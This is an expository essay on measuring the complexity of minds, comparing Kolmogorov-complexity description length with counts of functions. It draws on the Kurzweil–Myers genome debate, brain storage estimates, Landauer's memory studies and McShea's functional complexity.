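# Measuring the complexity of a mind by compressed description length and by number of functions

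## What it means to ask how complex a mind is

Researchers who try to measure the complexity of a mind have mostly asked either how long a complete description of it must be or how many different things it can do. "Mind" here means any system that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on it, such as an insect's brain or a trained neural network. Very simple devices can stand in for these systems to isolate a point.

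*Description length* measures how much it takes to specify a system, as the number of bits in a description from which somebody could rebuild the system, or at least its behaviour. *Function count* measures how much the system does, by counting the different functions it performs. A function here is a task, such as multiplying two numbers or finding the way home, rather than a part, such as a gear or a brain region. One might expect the two numbers to rise together, because a system that does more presumably needs more machinery, and more machinery takes longer to describe.

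Arithmetic casts doubt on that expectation. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, compares two devices that multiply. One is a *lookup table*, which stores every answer instead of computing it. A table of every product up to 100 × 100 has 10,000 entries, so at Choi's figure of about 7 bits an entry it takes about 70,000 bits. (This understates its size, since the largest product needs 14 bits.) The other device uses the method children learn at school, which takes about 800 bits: 700 for a 10 × 10 table and 100 for the rules for splitting numbers into digits and carrying. Both devices give the same answers for numbers up to 100, but only the school method can also compute 756 × 91, even though the table's description is almost ninety times as long.

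The example has a weakness, though. One can describe the table without listing its entries, as "all products up to 100 × 100." So we need to ask more precisely how long the shortest description is, and in what language.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each supplied the sharper form, independently, in the 1960s. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the standard account. Fix a *reference machine* U, meaning the computer or language in which one writes descriptions and counts their length. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x of 0s and 1s is then the length of the shortest program p that makes U print x and stop:

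K(x) = min { length of p : U(p) = x }

A string of 10,000 ones has a very small K because a one-line loop prints it. Only the number 10,000 in that loop depends on the string's length, and it takes about 14 bits. Lengthening such a string therefore adds little to K. In *Quantifying Structure* (1993), an instruction to print "01" twenty times takes 16 characters, and an instruction to print it a trillion times takes 31. The first 10,000 binary digits of pi look patternless to a human reader, but they also have a small K, because a short fixed program can print any number of digits of pi.

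Almost every record of ten thousand coin flips has a K, the length of the shortest program that outputs it, close to the record's own length. This is because there are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits, so among strings of a given length, fewer than one in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself. Many people consider this a flaw in K as a measure of complexity.

A program that contains the school method and a loop over all pairs of numbers prints the whole multiplication table, so the table's K is not far above the 800 bits of the school method, rather than near 70,000 bits. If the products are replaced with 10,000 random seven-bit numbers, as in a telephone directory, almost certainly no program much shorter than 70,000 bits will reproduce them, even though the device only looks things up. So even the shortest possible description of a device can be long when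 the device has few abilities.

The *conditional complexity* K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. Suppose y is 1101000101 and x is 0010111010, which is y with every digit flipped. Given y, the program for x can be "flip every digit". For ten-digit strings this saves nothing, because the instruction is about as long as the string. But if y records a million coin tosses and x is still y with every digit flipped, K(x) is about a million bits, while K(x|y) is the length of one small instruction. Kolmogorov gives the same warning about short strings in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1968; first published in Russian in 1965), where he calls it meaningless to ask how much 0110 conveys about 1100.

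Knowing y never lengthens the shortest description of x by more than a constant, so K(x|y) is at most about K(x). If y is unrelated to x, the two quantities are about equal. For minds, K(x|y) is most useful when x is a brain and y is something that helped to make it. For instance, K(brain | genome) is the length of the shortest description of an adult brain given the genome.

### Changing the reference machine

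A program that is short in one language can be long in another, which seems to make K a fact about languages. The *invariance theorem* limits the damage. For any two universal languages (languages in which one can write any program at all), there is a constant C such that, for every string x,

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C

The proof is short, and Grünwald and Vitányi illustrate it with Java and LISP. Putting a Java-to-LISP translator, written in LISP, in front of the shortest Java program that prints x gives a LISP program that prints x. So the LISP complexity of x is at most its Java complexity plus the length of the translator, which is the same for every x. The other half of the proof swaps the languages. *Quantifying Structure* gives an example with deliberately unrealistic numbers. If a string has a program of length 1,000,000 on an IBM PC, and a VAX can simulate a PC with a program of length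 200,000, then the string's complexity on the VAX is at most 1,200,000. The extra 200,000 hardly matters for a string whose shortest program has length one trillion.

The theorem puts no limit on the size of C, and *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) warns that it can be arbitrarily large in practice. In *Human Civilization I*, the complexity scientist Bar-Yam shows how to abuse this freedom. Any string s can be built into a machine so that the single digit 0 makes the machine print s. On that machine, s has a complexity of one bit, but only because the information is now in the machine, and any translator between that machine and an ordinary one must contain s. Similarly, a reference machine with a human brain built into it would make human minds extremely simple by this measure. A fair reference machine must therefore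 contain no special information about the objects it will describe.

Kolmogorov expected estimates from reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so that the complexity of *War and Peace* would be practically unique. He did not prove this. If he was right, the choice of machine hardly matters for a system whose description runs to millions of bits, but it could account for most of the measured complexity of a gene circuit with a few parts. Changing the machine can also shift two systems' complexities by up to C each, in opposite directions, so their ranking is safe only if they differ by more than 2C.

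### Why nobody can compute K

No program can compute K for every string x. Running every program, starting from the shortest, until one prints x doesn't work because some programs never stop, and no general procedure can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow.

No program can compute K, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a 10,000-bit program does compute K. A second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is at least 1,000,000 bits. The second program would be only a little over 10,000 bits long, since writing the number 1,000,000 takes only a few dozen bits. But by definition, no program under 1,000,000 bits can print that string, so the 10,000-bit program cannot exist. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) gives a stronger theorem, which says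 that even a program that gives no answer for most strings must sometimes be wrong if it answers for infinitely many.

Upper bounds on K(x) are easy to find, because K(x) is at most the length of any program that prints x. Ordinary compression software such as gzip produces such programs, since a compressed file together with the decompressor (whose length is fixed) is a program that prints the original file. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that one can always exhibit a program but cannot, in general, certify that it is the shortest. Grünwald and Vitányi quote Barron and Cover's line "You know, but you do not know you know" to describe this. A long enough search will lower the bound to K(x), but the searcher cannot tell when it has.

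A file that compresses to almost nothing is simple, but a file that barely compresses isn't necessarily complex. For example, gzip can barely shorten the digits of pi, yet a tiny program can print them all. A map of a brain's connections that gzip can't shrink could likewise be complex, or it could have a short description that gzip can't produce. Estimates in bits for real brains and networks are therefore, at best, upper bounds on their complexity.

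### From a mind to a string

K applies to strings, so we have to describe a brain as a string before we can compress it. This means choosing a *level of description* (the grain, such as molecules, synapses or behaviour), listing the variables at that level, deciding how precisely to record each one, and putting them in an agreed order. States that are indistinguishable at the chosen grain get the same string.

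The level of detail we choose can affect the length of a description more than anything else. Bar-Yam calculates that recording the position and momentum of every atom in a mole of helium, about four grams of gas, at 0°C and atmospheric pressure takes about 1.24 × 10²⁵ bits. Describing only how the gas behaves in bulk takes one line of text, giving the energy, the volume, the number of atoms and the name of the element. Choi gives the simpler example of a neural network, whose description is twice as long when its weights are stored at 32 bits each as when they are stored at 16. Compression can remove repetition, but it can't determine whether the extra digits were worth recording.

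Suppose the grain is settled. There are still three different things one might compress.

- The *seed* is what the mind grows from, such as a genome or the code of a learning program. Kolmogorov had this case in view in 1965, with a question about the "quantity of hereditary information" needed to reproduce a particular form of roach. Kolmogorov thought the algorithmic definition gave the right answer in principle, and that a reliable estimate would be hard to get.
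- The *developed system* is the mind after growth and learning: an adult brain, or a trained network with all its weights.
- The *input-output behaviour* leaves out the insides altogether. Bar-Yam writes it as a function a = f(e), where e is the state of the environment and a is the system's response. Its complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes f, a definition that *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines* (2019) sets out.

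Describing a system's behaviour case by case takes the longest description, even though it leaves out the wiring. A system with 30 on-off sensors and a single yes-or-no response has 2³⁰ possible inputs, so a full list of its responses takes about a billion bits. Bar-Yam concludes that the most compact description of behaviour will often be a description of the structure that produces it, from which the reader can derive the responses.

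The three complexities constrain one another. A description of the developed system that is detailed enough to run also produces the behaviour, so the behaviour's K is at most the developed system's K plus a constant. It can be much smaller, because two devices that respond identically in every situation have the same behavioural K, however complex their internals are.

*Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, lists among the basic properties of K an inequality that links the seed to the developed system: up to a constant, K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f). A computation can add no more information than its own program contains. If we treat growth and learning as a computation that starts from the seed and takes in experience and accidents, then the developed system's K is at most the sum of the information in the seed, the experience, the accidents and the rules of growth. An adult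 brain may well need a far longer description than its genome does, but the extra information must come from experience, accidents or the rules of growth.

"The complexity of the human mind" could thus mean any of three numbers, which may be very different. Function counts describe behaviour, since they count what a system does under fixed conditions and ignore how it is built, but the count depends on how the person counting separates one function from another.

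### Complexity and intelligence

Neither number measures intelligence. Choi writes that "In practice, intelligence is what gets tasks done correctly", and the definition of K doesn't mention correctness. Choi compares a program for addition with one for multiplication. Both handle numbers of any length, but the multiplication program is longer because it has to include a multiplication table. Choi calls multiplication more complex "but not more intelligent". One can reject Choi's definition of intelligence and still accept this distinction, since a telephone directory is long without being intelligent.

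Still, people do use one measure as a stand-in for the other, and they have some reason to. People ordinarily judge insects to be below humans on both measures, and a theorem also seems to support the substitution. The computer scientist Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, studies predictors, which are programs that read a sequence of bits and guess the next one. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proves that a predictor able to learn every computable sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more.

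A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n bits, even with unlimited time and data. For any such predictor p, there is a sequence whose next bit is always the opposite of p's prediction. A program for this sequence needs only p and an instruction to flip its output, so the sequence is hardly more complex than p. But p predicts every bit wrong, so it cannot learn the sequence. The sequence's complexity must therefore be above n, and so must p's, give or take a constant.

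Greater complexity does not by itself let a predictor learn more, however. A predictor that always guesses 0 is about as simple as a program can be, and Legg notes that it learns arbitrarily complex sequences, provided they end in an unbroken run of zeros. A second predictor might ignore its input, output a million stored coin flips as its first million guesses, and guess 0 ever after. Its complexity is about a million bits, and it learns exactly the same sequences as the first.

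## The case for compressing a developed mind

Defenders of description length can accept that the predictor gains nothing from its million memorised coin flips. They want to measure how much there is to a mind, and for that a length in bits has advantages over a count of abilities.

Measuring a mind by its compressed description length doesn't require a list of its functions. Bar-Yam imagines that people find an object orbiting one of the planets and flashing a light on and off. It could be a recording, a communication device or something alive. Observers couldn't list its functions because they wouldn't know what it was for, but they could still ask how much information it takes to describe the flashes and how they depend on events nearby. That amount is the complexity of the object's behaviour.

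A complete description of a brain also covers whatever a list of tasks would miss. Suppose a crow can solve a kind of puzzle that no experimenter has thought to set. A count of the crow's observed functions would leave out this ability, but a complete description of its brain would include the wiring behind it. In principle, somebody could run that description on a computer, put the simulated crow in any environment and count its functions there, whereas the count alone would not be enough to reconstruct the crow.

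Description length can be used to compare minds made of different materials, since a brain, a circuit board and an ant colony can each be written as a string of bits at a similar level of detail. The description also grows as the mind learns. A coarse list of functions might give a trainee London taxi driver and a qualified one the same score, because both can find their way around a city. But the qualified driver has memorised thousands of streets, and a description of that driver's brain has to include them.

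### Why the adult and not the seed

A compressed description of the genome would leave out what a person learns. If identical twins grow up in different countries, one speaking Finnish and the other Japanese, their genomes don't show which language each speaks. A person also has the same genome at birth and in adulthood, so the genome's complexity can't distinguish a newborn's mind from an adult's.

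Genome length is also a poor measure of a mind's complexity. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs (the chemical "letters" of the genome), while the salamander in Bar-Yam's survey has about 100 billion. Few people would conclude that the salamander's mind is thirty times as complex as a person's. Bar-Yam suggests that the ability to regrow limbs may take extra instructions.

A compressed description of an adult brain can still use the genome. If the shortest way to specify the brain is to give its genome and life history and have a computer simulate its growth, then K is the length of that description.

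In the podcast episode *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger*, from Brain Inspired, the neurobiologist Hiesinger contrasts the large amount of information needed to describe a grown brain bit by bit with the very small amount needed to grow it, and says nobody can predict the end point without growing it. But defenders of the view don't always notice that if growth were pure computation, with nothing coming in from outside, the grown brain would have hardly more Kolmogorov complexity than the seed and the rules of growth. The bit-by-bit description would be long, but it wouldn't be the shortest one. Growth would have used a great deal of computing time, which Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure.

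The same goes for some kinds of learning. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and the trained program is a file of roughly 300 megabytes. Anyone with the training code, the rules of Go and the random numbers used in training could regenerate that file exactly. If the random numbers also came from a short program, the trained player's K is tiny, even though it beats every human. Description length therefore fully counts what a mind takes in from the world but hardly counts what it works out by itself. A defender could repair this by allowing only programs that finish within a fixed time, but would then have to choose that time.

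### Does the genome limit the brain?

In 2010 the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the biologist PZ Myers quarrelled in public over how much can be learned about the brain from the genome. Kurzweil argued that the design of the brain is in the genome, so it cannot be more complex than the genome. Myers quotes Kurzweil's arithmetic in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. Three billion base pairs at two bits each make six billion bits, which Kurzweil rounded to 800 million bytes. Compression reduces this to 50 million bytes. About half of that is for the brain, which gives 25 million bytes, or a million lines of code.

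Myers called the premise "utterly false", arguing that the genome contains molecular tools and some conditional logic for using them, and that the brain emerges as billions of cells interact with each other and their surroundings. One of Myers's examples is RHEB, a protein only 184 amino acids long that helps to control how cells multiply. Biologists had to find its role by changing one protein and measuring what happened to others, because nobody could have worked it out from the sequence.

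The inequality that links a seed to the system that grows from it resolves a good part of this. Written out for an adult brain, it is

K(adult) ≤ K(genome) + K(experience) + K(developmental chance) + K(physical rules) + constant

To see why, imagine a program that contains the fertilised egg, a record of everything that reached the growing body from outside, a record of every random event that affected its growth, and the laws of physics. The program simulates the egg, feeds in the outside events and the accidents at the right moments, and prints the state of the brain at age thirty. Its length is the sum of those records plus some code to combine them, so K(adult) can't be greater than that. (The egg contains more than DNA, but Bar-Yam guesses that its other structures add only 10⁴ to 10⁶ bits.)

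This program would not require biologists to understand how RHEB interacts with its partners. The simulated egg would make the proteins, and the simulated physics would make them interact. Myers is right that the simulation would be enormous, but that affects the program's running time, not its length. Myers also objects that the genome is the data and the growth of the organism is the program. That may be the better way to think about it, but the sum on the right-hand side includes both.

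Kurzweil replied to Myers that the genome argument was never a plan for reverse-engineering the brain, only an argument from information theory about how complex its design could be. Myers (2010) made a better argument in his second response, *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*. He wrote that a seed sets no upper limit on a process if later events keep adding information to it. For example, the number of transistors in an Intel chip doesn't limit the complexity of the operating systems and games that people will run on it. This is correct, and in the inequality the added information belongs to K(experience), which corresponds to the software loaded onto the chip and can be far larger than K(genome). The genome alone is therefore no upper bound for an adult brain.

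Development adds no design information to a newborn's brain, although growth, like a short program that draws an intricate picture, can seem to produce useful structure from nothing. Suppose that a newborn needs one particular set of connections, say between the neurons that detect hunger and those that control sucking, and that it takes 100 bits to single this set out from all the useless alternatives. Unless chemistry happens to favour those connections, only about one genome in 2¹⁰⁰ will grow them, so natural selection puts about 100 bits into the DNA when it settles on such a genome. Those bits may be scattered over many genes, in a form that no biologist can read, but growth didn't supply them. Learning within a lifetime does add some design information, because information comes in through the senses, as when the Finnish-speaking twin picked up vocabulary from other people.

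Chemistry favours some connections over others, so the laws of physics surely contribute some design information of their own. But crow, octopus and human brains all develop under the same physics, so physics can't account for the differences between them.

Chance is the remaining factor. Kurzweil had also pointed out that the brain's structure is repetitive. The cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times. This repetition adds little to the length of a description, since the number ten billion takes only 34 bits. Myers replied that every neuron of a given type is "as unique as a snowflake", that the genome doesn't specify these differences, and that a brain made of identical copies wouldn't work.

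Kurzweil is right about the inborn design that people share, while Myers is right about the full detail of any particular brain and about what an adult has learned. If a brain needs its neurons to vary but it doesn't much matter how, a program can generate the variation with a short random-number routine and produce a working human brain, though not any particular person's. But a description of Kurzweil's own brain has to record the variations that actually occurred. If chance settled just one bit at each of 10¹⁵ synapses (the junctions between neurons), the record would take 10¹⁵ bits, more than 100,000 times as many as the genome contains.

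Even for the shared design, the bound doesn't show that a million lines of code would be enough. It applies to a program that simulates an embryo molecule by molecule, which nobody could run. A program fast enough to be useful would have to skip simulating the molecules, and it might be much longer. It is also unclear why the brain should need only half of the genome, since many genes serve both the brain and the rest of the body. The safer figure is the uncompressed six billion bits, or 750 megabytes, which is still small compared with most estimates for the adult brain.

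The blog post *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* estimates the other terms. It assumes that at most 10 to 15 per cent of the genome carries relevant information, which comes to 75 to 115 megabytes. It counts experience as 150 megabytes of text, a high estimate of the language that an American child overhears before the age of ten. A college degree, counted as 32 courses with a 500-page book each, adds only about 5.5 megabytes. The post concludes that adult human intelligence probably fits into less than 300 megabytes.

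The weak point is that the post allows almost nothing for sight, hearing and touch. It argues that what adults say contains most of what a child needs to know about everyday objects, and that blind children grow up intelligent. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe an intelligent adult in general, and the post openly leaves out randomness and individual character. But the argument doesn't bound the complexity of a particular person, whose brain has changed in response to things that nobody put into words.

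### Counting the connections

The largest estimates come from listing a brain's parts. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute published the *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap*, a study of what it would take to copy a human brain into a computer so that the copy behaves like the original. Their storage table starts from coarse maps of brain regions and works down to molecules. Some of its rows are:

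| Level of description | What one has to list | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Brain regions | 10⁵ regions, 10⁷ connections | 30 megabytes |
| Populations of neurons | 10⁸ populations, 10¹³ connections | 50 terabytes |
| Spiking neural network | 10¹¹ neurons, 10¹⁵ connections | 8,000 terabytes |
| Electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments, 10 variables each | 10,000 terabytes |
| Proteins | 10¹⁶ compartments, 10³ substances each | 10⁷ terabytes |
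| Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ terabytes |

The storage needed for the same brain grows by a factor of about 10¹⁹ from the coarsest of these rows to the finest. People usually quote the row for the spiking neural network, a model in which each neuron either sends a pulse or doesn't. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, considers this the most likely level for a working copy. Each connection takes eight bytes, four to identify the neurons it joins and four to store its current state, so 10¹⁵ connections take 8,000 terabytes, or 6.4 × 10¹⁶ bits.

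Four bytes is tight for the wiring because it can distinguish only about 4 billion neurons, and the brain in the table has 100 billion. A full address would need 37 bits, but addresses can be shorter because most connections run between neighbours. Bar-Yam uses full addresses and 10⁴ synapses per neuron to calculate that the wiring alone takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ bits. Each synapse's strength and chemistry take no more than 10 bits, which adds at most another 10¹⁶. After allowing for short-range connections, Bar-Yam estimates 10¹⁶ bits for the whole.

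These are storage requirements, so they are only upper bounds on K. Nobody has tried to compress such a list, because nobody has one. Brain scanning suggests how much a raw record can shrink. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, imaging a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce about 10²¹ bytes, while the map of connections extracted from the images would take a few petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes). The map is more than 100,000 times smaller, but it discards too much detail for the images to be recovered from it.

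Other estimates count what the synapses could store and leave out the wiring. AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain* starts from 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, several times fewer than the *Roadmap* assumes, and gets 180 to 320 terabytes, or one byte per synapse. Its best guess is lower, 10 to 100 terabytes, because most computational neuroscientists give that range. The theoretical estimates of a synapse's capacity that the Future of Humanity Institute cites also vary. Models of associative memory give slightly under 1 bit, a model fitted to one type of cell in the cerebellum gives 0.25 bits, and arguments from geometry give 3 to 5 bits.

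The *Roadmap* also collects about a dozen earlier estimates of the brain's memory, a few of which show how poorly a method can measure what it is meant to. John von Neumann's 10²⁰ bits is the space needed to store every nerve impulse of a lifetime, most of which leave no trace. Another estimate, which treats memories as relations between neurons, comes to 10⁸⁴³² bits, which according to a footnote is more than physics allows any object to hold. Kurzweil's 1999 estimate, also on the list, is 10¹² bits. That is 5,000 times the 25 million bytes he later allowed for the brain's design, but the two figures are consistent because the 1999 estimate is for what the brain can hold, not what it starts with.

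### Measuring what people remember

One can also estimate how much a mind holds by testing what people remember, without considering the brain's hardware. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated how fast people take in information that they can still use later. In the reading task, people read 180 words a minute and kept about 0.4 bits per word, or 1.2 bits a second. Picture recognition gave 2.3 bits a second. Over the waking hours of 70 years, these rates add up to 1.8 billion and 3.4 billion bits.

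People also forget, so Landauer used an intake of 2 bits a second and a loss of one billionth of the store every second. At those rates the store stops growing when it reaches 2 billion bits, because it then loses 2 bits a second as well. After 70 years it would hold about 1.4 billion bits. Landauer concluded that a normal adult remembers about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* defends this way of measuring on the grounds that the brain is highly redundant, so the existence of a synapse doesn't prove that it adds to memory.

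Landauer made an independent check from people's knowledge of words, extended over 15 domains of knowledge, and got half a billion bits, or about 33 million per domain. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), whose figures Gwern reproduces, provide another check by estimating how many bits a person must learn to know a language. Their best guesses are 750 bits for the phonemes (the basic sounds), 400,000 for the sounds of words and 12 million for what the words mean. The total is about 1.5 megabytes, nearly all of it meaning. The estimate for meaning is also by far the least certain, ranging from about 550,000 to 40 million bits, a range that includes Landauer's 33 million per domain.

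Gwern adds an estimate based on flashcards. People who use software that schedules their reviews can maintain 200 to 300 new facts a year for each minute of daily practice. Ten minutes a day for 80 years gives at most 240,000 facts, or 240 megabytes at a generous kilobyte per fact. The ten minutes is arbitrary, and practising two hours a day would raise the limit twelvefold. Still, estimates from methods with little in common repeatedly fall within about a factor of ten of Landauer's billion bits.

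Bar-Yam tried an even cruder method, estimating how much people have to write to describe an animal's behaviour. At roughly one bit per character, with an allowance for pictures, a fish takes a few pages (3 × 10⁴ bits), a frog a chapter or two (3 × 10⁵), a tiger a book (3 × 10⁶) and an ape a few books (10⁷). Bar-Yam puts a human at about 30 books, or 10⁸ bits, partly because that is how many textbooks a college education uses. A book about tigers relies on a reader who already knows what stalking and hunger are, and Bar-Yam concedes that this is the greatest source of uncertainty in such estimates. The length of a book also depends on how much people care to write about the animal.

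### A gap of more than ten million

Put in bits and rounded, the main estimates look like this:

| What the figure describes | How one gets it | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Every connection and its present state | 8 bytes for each of 10¹⁵ synapses | 6 × 10¹⁶ |
| Everything a person does in a lifetime | 1,000 bits for each of 10⁹ seconds | 10¹² |
| The inherited seed | 2 bits for each base pair | 6 × 10⁹ |
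| What an adult has learned and can recall | Memory tests | 10⁹ |
| Human behaviour, to a human reader | Length of books | 10⁸ |
| Knowledge of one language | Sounds, words and meanings | 10⁷ |

The 8,000 terabytes are about 64 million times Landauer's billion bits and about 5 billion times the figure for language. The language figure is small because it covers only one thing that a person knows. The gap between the figures for connections and memories is harder to explain, because both are supposed to describe a whole adult.

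A more conservative count doesn't close this gap. Suppose we drop each synapse's momentary state and keep only its strength, which takes about 4.7 bits by a measurement Gwern cites. Suppose we also use a lower synapse count of 2.5 × 10¹⁴, from the middle of AI Impacts' range. With four bytes per synapse for the wiring, the total is about 9 × 10¹⁵ bits, only seven times smaller than before. Leaving out the wiring altogether, which is hard to justify, still leaves about 10¹⁵ bits, a million times what people can recall.

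Some of the remainder is knowledge that Landauer's tests didn't reach, because they measured what people retain from reading and looking at pictures. Nobody can recite how to ride a bicycle or recognise a face in poor light, yet a complete description of a person must include both. But it is hard to see how these skills could add up to 10¹⁵ bits. Gwern cites the engineer Eric Drexler, who noted in 2019 that computer vision models of about 500 megabytes came close to human performance on many tasks. Visual processing takes up perhaps a fifth of the brain. If the rest of the brain needed storage in proportion, the whole would come to 2.5 gigabytes, or 2 × 10¹⁰ bits. Gwern points out that the comparison could fail because brains may store things much less efficiently than these models do, or because human vision may do a great deal that the tests didn't cover.

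Inefficient storage would itself explain much of the gap. People who have lost a hemisphere to epilepsy surgery typically recover well, though sometimes with side effects, and the elderly stay recognisably themselves while their brains shrink. Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because their brains have so much more capacity than their memories require. If that is right, most of the synaptic detail could be different without changing what the person knows. That detail would still lengthen a description of the synapses, since K includes noise as well as useful detail.

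Bar-Yam was at first reluctant to accept the smaller estimates, because closing the gap between them and the 10¹⁶ bits of wiring would mean treating more than 99.999 per cent of the neurons' parameters as irrelevant to behaviour. But a person lives for about 10⁹ seconds, and 1,000 bits should be plenty to describe what the person does in each second, so a lifetime of behaviour takes at most 10¹² bits. This calculation led Bar-Yam to conclude that most of the wiring must be redundant or never affect behaviour, and to estimate the complexity of a human being at 10¹⁰ bits, give or take a factor of 100.

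The argument from time bounds only the description of what a person did, but a mind also includes what the person would have done in other circumstances. For example, someone who speaks Finnish but never uses it leaves no Finnish in the record of their life. Bar-Yam acknowledges that describing a person's responses to arbitrary circumstances might take more bits than the final estimate, though still far fewer than 10¹⁶. That upper limit is a judgement that no measurement yet supports.

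So the figures measure different things. Rebuilding a particular brain, synapse by synapse, would take something like the thousands of terabytes, while a system that knows what a particular adult knows may need only a few gigabytes. The case for compressing the developed system is the same for both, but it gives no definite number until its defenders say which they mean to describe.

### From an average brain to one person

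Gwern asks how many more bits it would take to describe a particular person, given an encoding of an average human brain. This quantity is the conditional complexity K(person | average brain), and Gwern suspects that it is small compared with K(average brain).

Knowing one person's synapses would almost certainly save little in describing another's, because the two sets don't correspond one to one. It is hard to say what an average wiring diagram would be. This matters for Gwern's question of whether one could reconstruct a person from diaries and other records. Somebody who typed 100 words a minute in every waking moment of a long life would produce about 22 gigabytes of text, less than one part in 350,000 of the *Roadmap*'s 8,000 terabytes. That text would be more than large enough to hold Landauer's 125 megabytes, although it might not contain the right information.

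The inherited part of the difference is certainly small. One person's genome differs from a reference genome by perhaps 5 million small mutations and 2,500 larger changes. A file listing them takes about 125 megabytes with one method and perhaps a few megabytes with a better one, compared with 750 megabytes for the whole genome.

Gwern then argues from predictability. Across thousands of traits, twin studies attribute about half of the variation between people to genes, and a few scores for intelligence and personality, taking up 100 bits at most, predict a surprising amount about someone's life. But for a trait that follows a bell curve, a predictor that explains half of the variance shortens the description of a person's score by exactly half a bit, however precisely one records it. Good predictions about coarse traits are therefore very weak evidence of how many bits a person's memories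 take up.

Contrary to Gwern, Bar-Yam expects most of what characterises a person's behaviour to be specific to that person. Bar-Yam argues that a machine would need a name, a family history, a profession, opinions and a personality to pass for human in more than a casual conversation. But these don't take much space. Gwern allows less than a megabyte for an entire autobiography, and thinks a childhood memory that nobody can recall is unlikely to be essential to who someone is.

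How much an individual adds to the description of an average brain probably depends on how much of what people remember is shared. The estimate of 115 megabytes for the relevant part of the genome, about 9 × 10⁸ bits, can serve as the size of the inborn design, and Landauer's 10⁹ bits as the size of the memories. If most adults in the same culture share nine-tenths of those memories, such as the language and what a kitchen looks like, then the average brain takes about 1.8 × 10⁹ bits to describe and the individual adds only 10⁸, or 12.5 megabytes. If they share only a tenth, the average brain takes about 10⁹ bits and the individual adds about 9 × 10⁸.

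## The case for counting the functions a mind performs

Most of the bits in a synapse-by-synapse description of a brain may make no difference to what the person knows or does. Suppose an injury randomly rewires part of someone's brain, and they can no longer recognise faces. The shortest description of the brain probably gets longer, because random connections compress worse than organised ones, but few people would say the injury made the person's mind more complex. A function count goes down, because the person can do one thing fewer, and adding random detail to the brain raises the count only if the detail makes a new task possible.

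Counting functions also gives credit for what a mind works out by itself. Training hardly changes AlphaGo Zero's Kolmogorov complexity, but the trained program can play Go and the untrained one can't, which is a difference of one function. (The difference would still be one if the trained program played badly.)

McShea (2000), in *Functional Complexity in Organisms*, starts from the everyday judgement that a cat is more capable than a clam because it can do more. McShea defines an organism's functional complexity as the number of different functions it performs. Copies don't count, so a cell with 100 mitochondria may have the same number of functions as an otherwise identical cell with ten. Repetition adds little to the number of functions or to the compressed description length, whereas random detail lengthens the description without adding functions.

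The judgement about cats is hard to prove, though. McShea writes that nobody has compiled a list of functions for any organism or has a reliable method for compiling one. Clams may have many functions that humans find hard to imagine because human life is so different. McShea also admits that other pairs are less clear-cut. For example, a squirrel doesn't obviously have more functions than a squid.

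### What a trait is for and what it does

Biologists use "function" in two senses. In the *selected-effects* sense, a trait's function is the task for which natural selection favoured it. In the *causal-role* sense, it is whatever the trait now contributes to some ability of the organism, regardless of history.

McShea illustrates functional complexity with tools, because people know what tools are for. A typical screwdriver has one function, while a Swiss Army knife serves as a screwdriver, can opener, knife and saw. Design determines a tool's functions as natural selection determines an organism's, so anyone can look up the true list. Using the screwdriver to open a tin of paint gives it a new function in the causal-role sense, but not in the sense that depends on design.

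McShea adopts the selected-effects sense because it simplifies the later argument about parts, and thinks that a causal-role version would also work. The choice matters a great deal for minds. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently most people couldn't read, so natural selection can hardly have shaped the brain for reading. A strict selected-effects count would therefore give the same score to someone who can read, write software and play the violin as to someone who can do none of these. It would also leave out the ability of bumblebees in laboratories to learn to roll a ball to a target for a drop of sugar, which presumably none of their ancestors did.

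So anyone who wants to compare minds, rather than species, has to count causal roles. They then have to give up natural selection as the criterion for what counts as one function, a criterion McShea relies on.

### Five difficulties

McShea raises five difficulties with counting functions, and doesn't claim to have solved them all.

A plain count of functions ignores how well an animal performs each one. Black bears can climb trees, but grey squirrels climb them better. McShea suggests that a proper measure would weight each function by how well the animal performs it, but then treats functions as present or absent. Even a plain count needs a standard of success. Whether a beginner counts as able to play chess, as a grandmaster does, depends on how high that standard is.

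Functions can also overlap. A monkey feeds and moves about more or less independently, so these are two functions. A baleen whale feeds by swimming forward so that water passes through its filters, and McShea would count its feeding and swimming together as more than one function but less than two. Strictly, one should measure a "quantity of function" and not a whole number, but McShea keeps whole numbers because they are easier to follow. One could measure the overlap by counting the extra bits needed to describe the machinery for swimming after describing the machinery for feeding, but then the function count would depend on description length, which it was supposed to replace.

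Functions also contain smaller functions. Walking depends on leg movements, which depend on muscle contractions, which depend on the contractions of individual fibres. Counting at every level would be an enormous job, so McShea counts only functions that directly affect how the whole organism performs. By McShea's test, circulation counts but the work of one small blood vessel doesn't count separately, because if that vessel is blocked, the body can usually grow new ones around the blockage and circulation continues. By the same rule, finding the way home would count as a function of a bee's mind, but detecting one edge in its field of view wouldn't.

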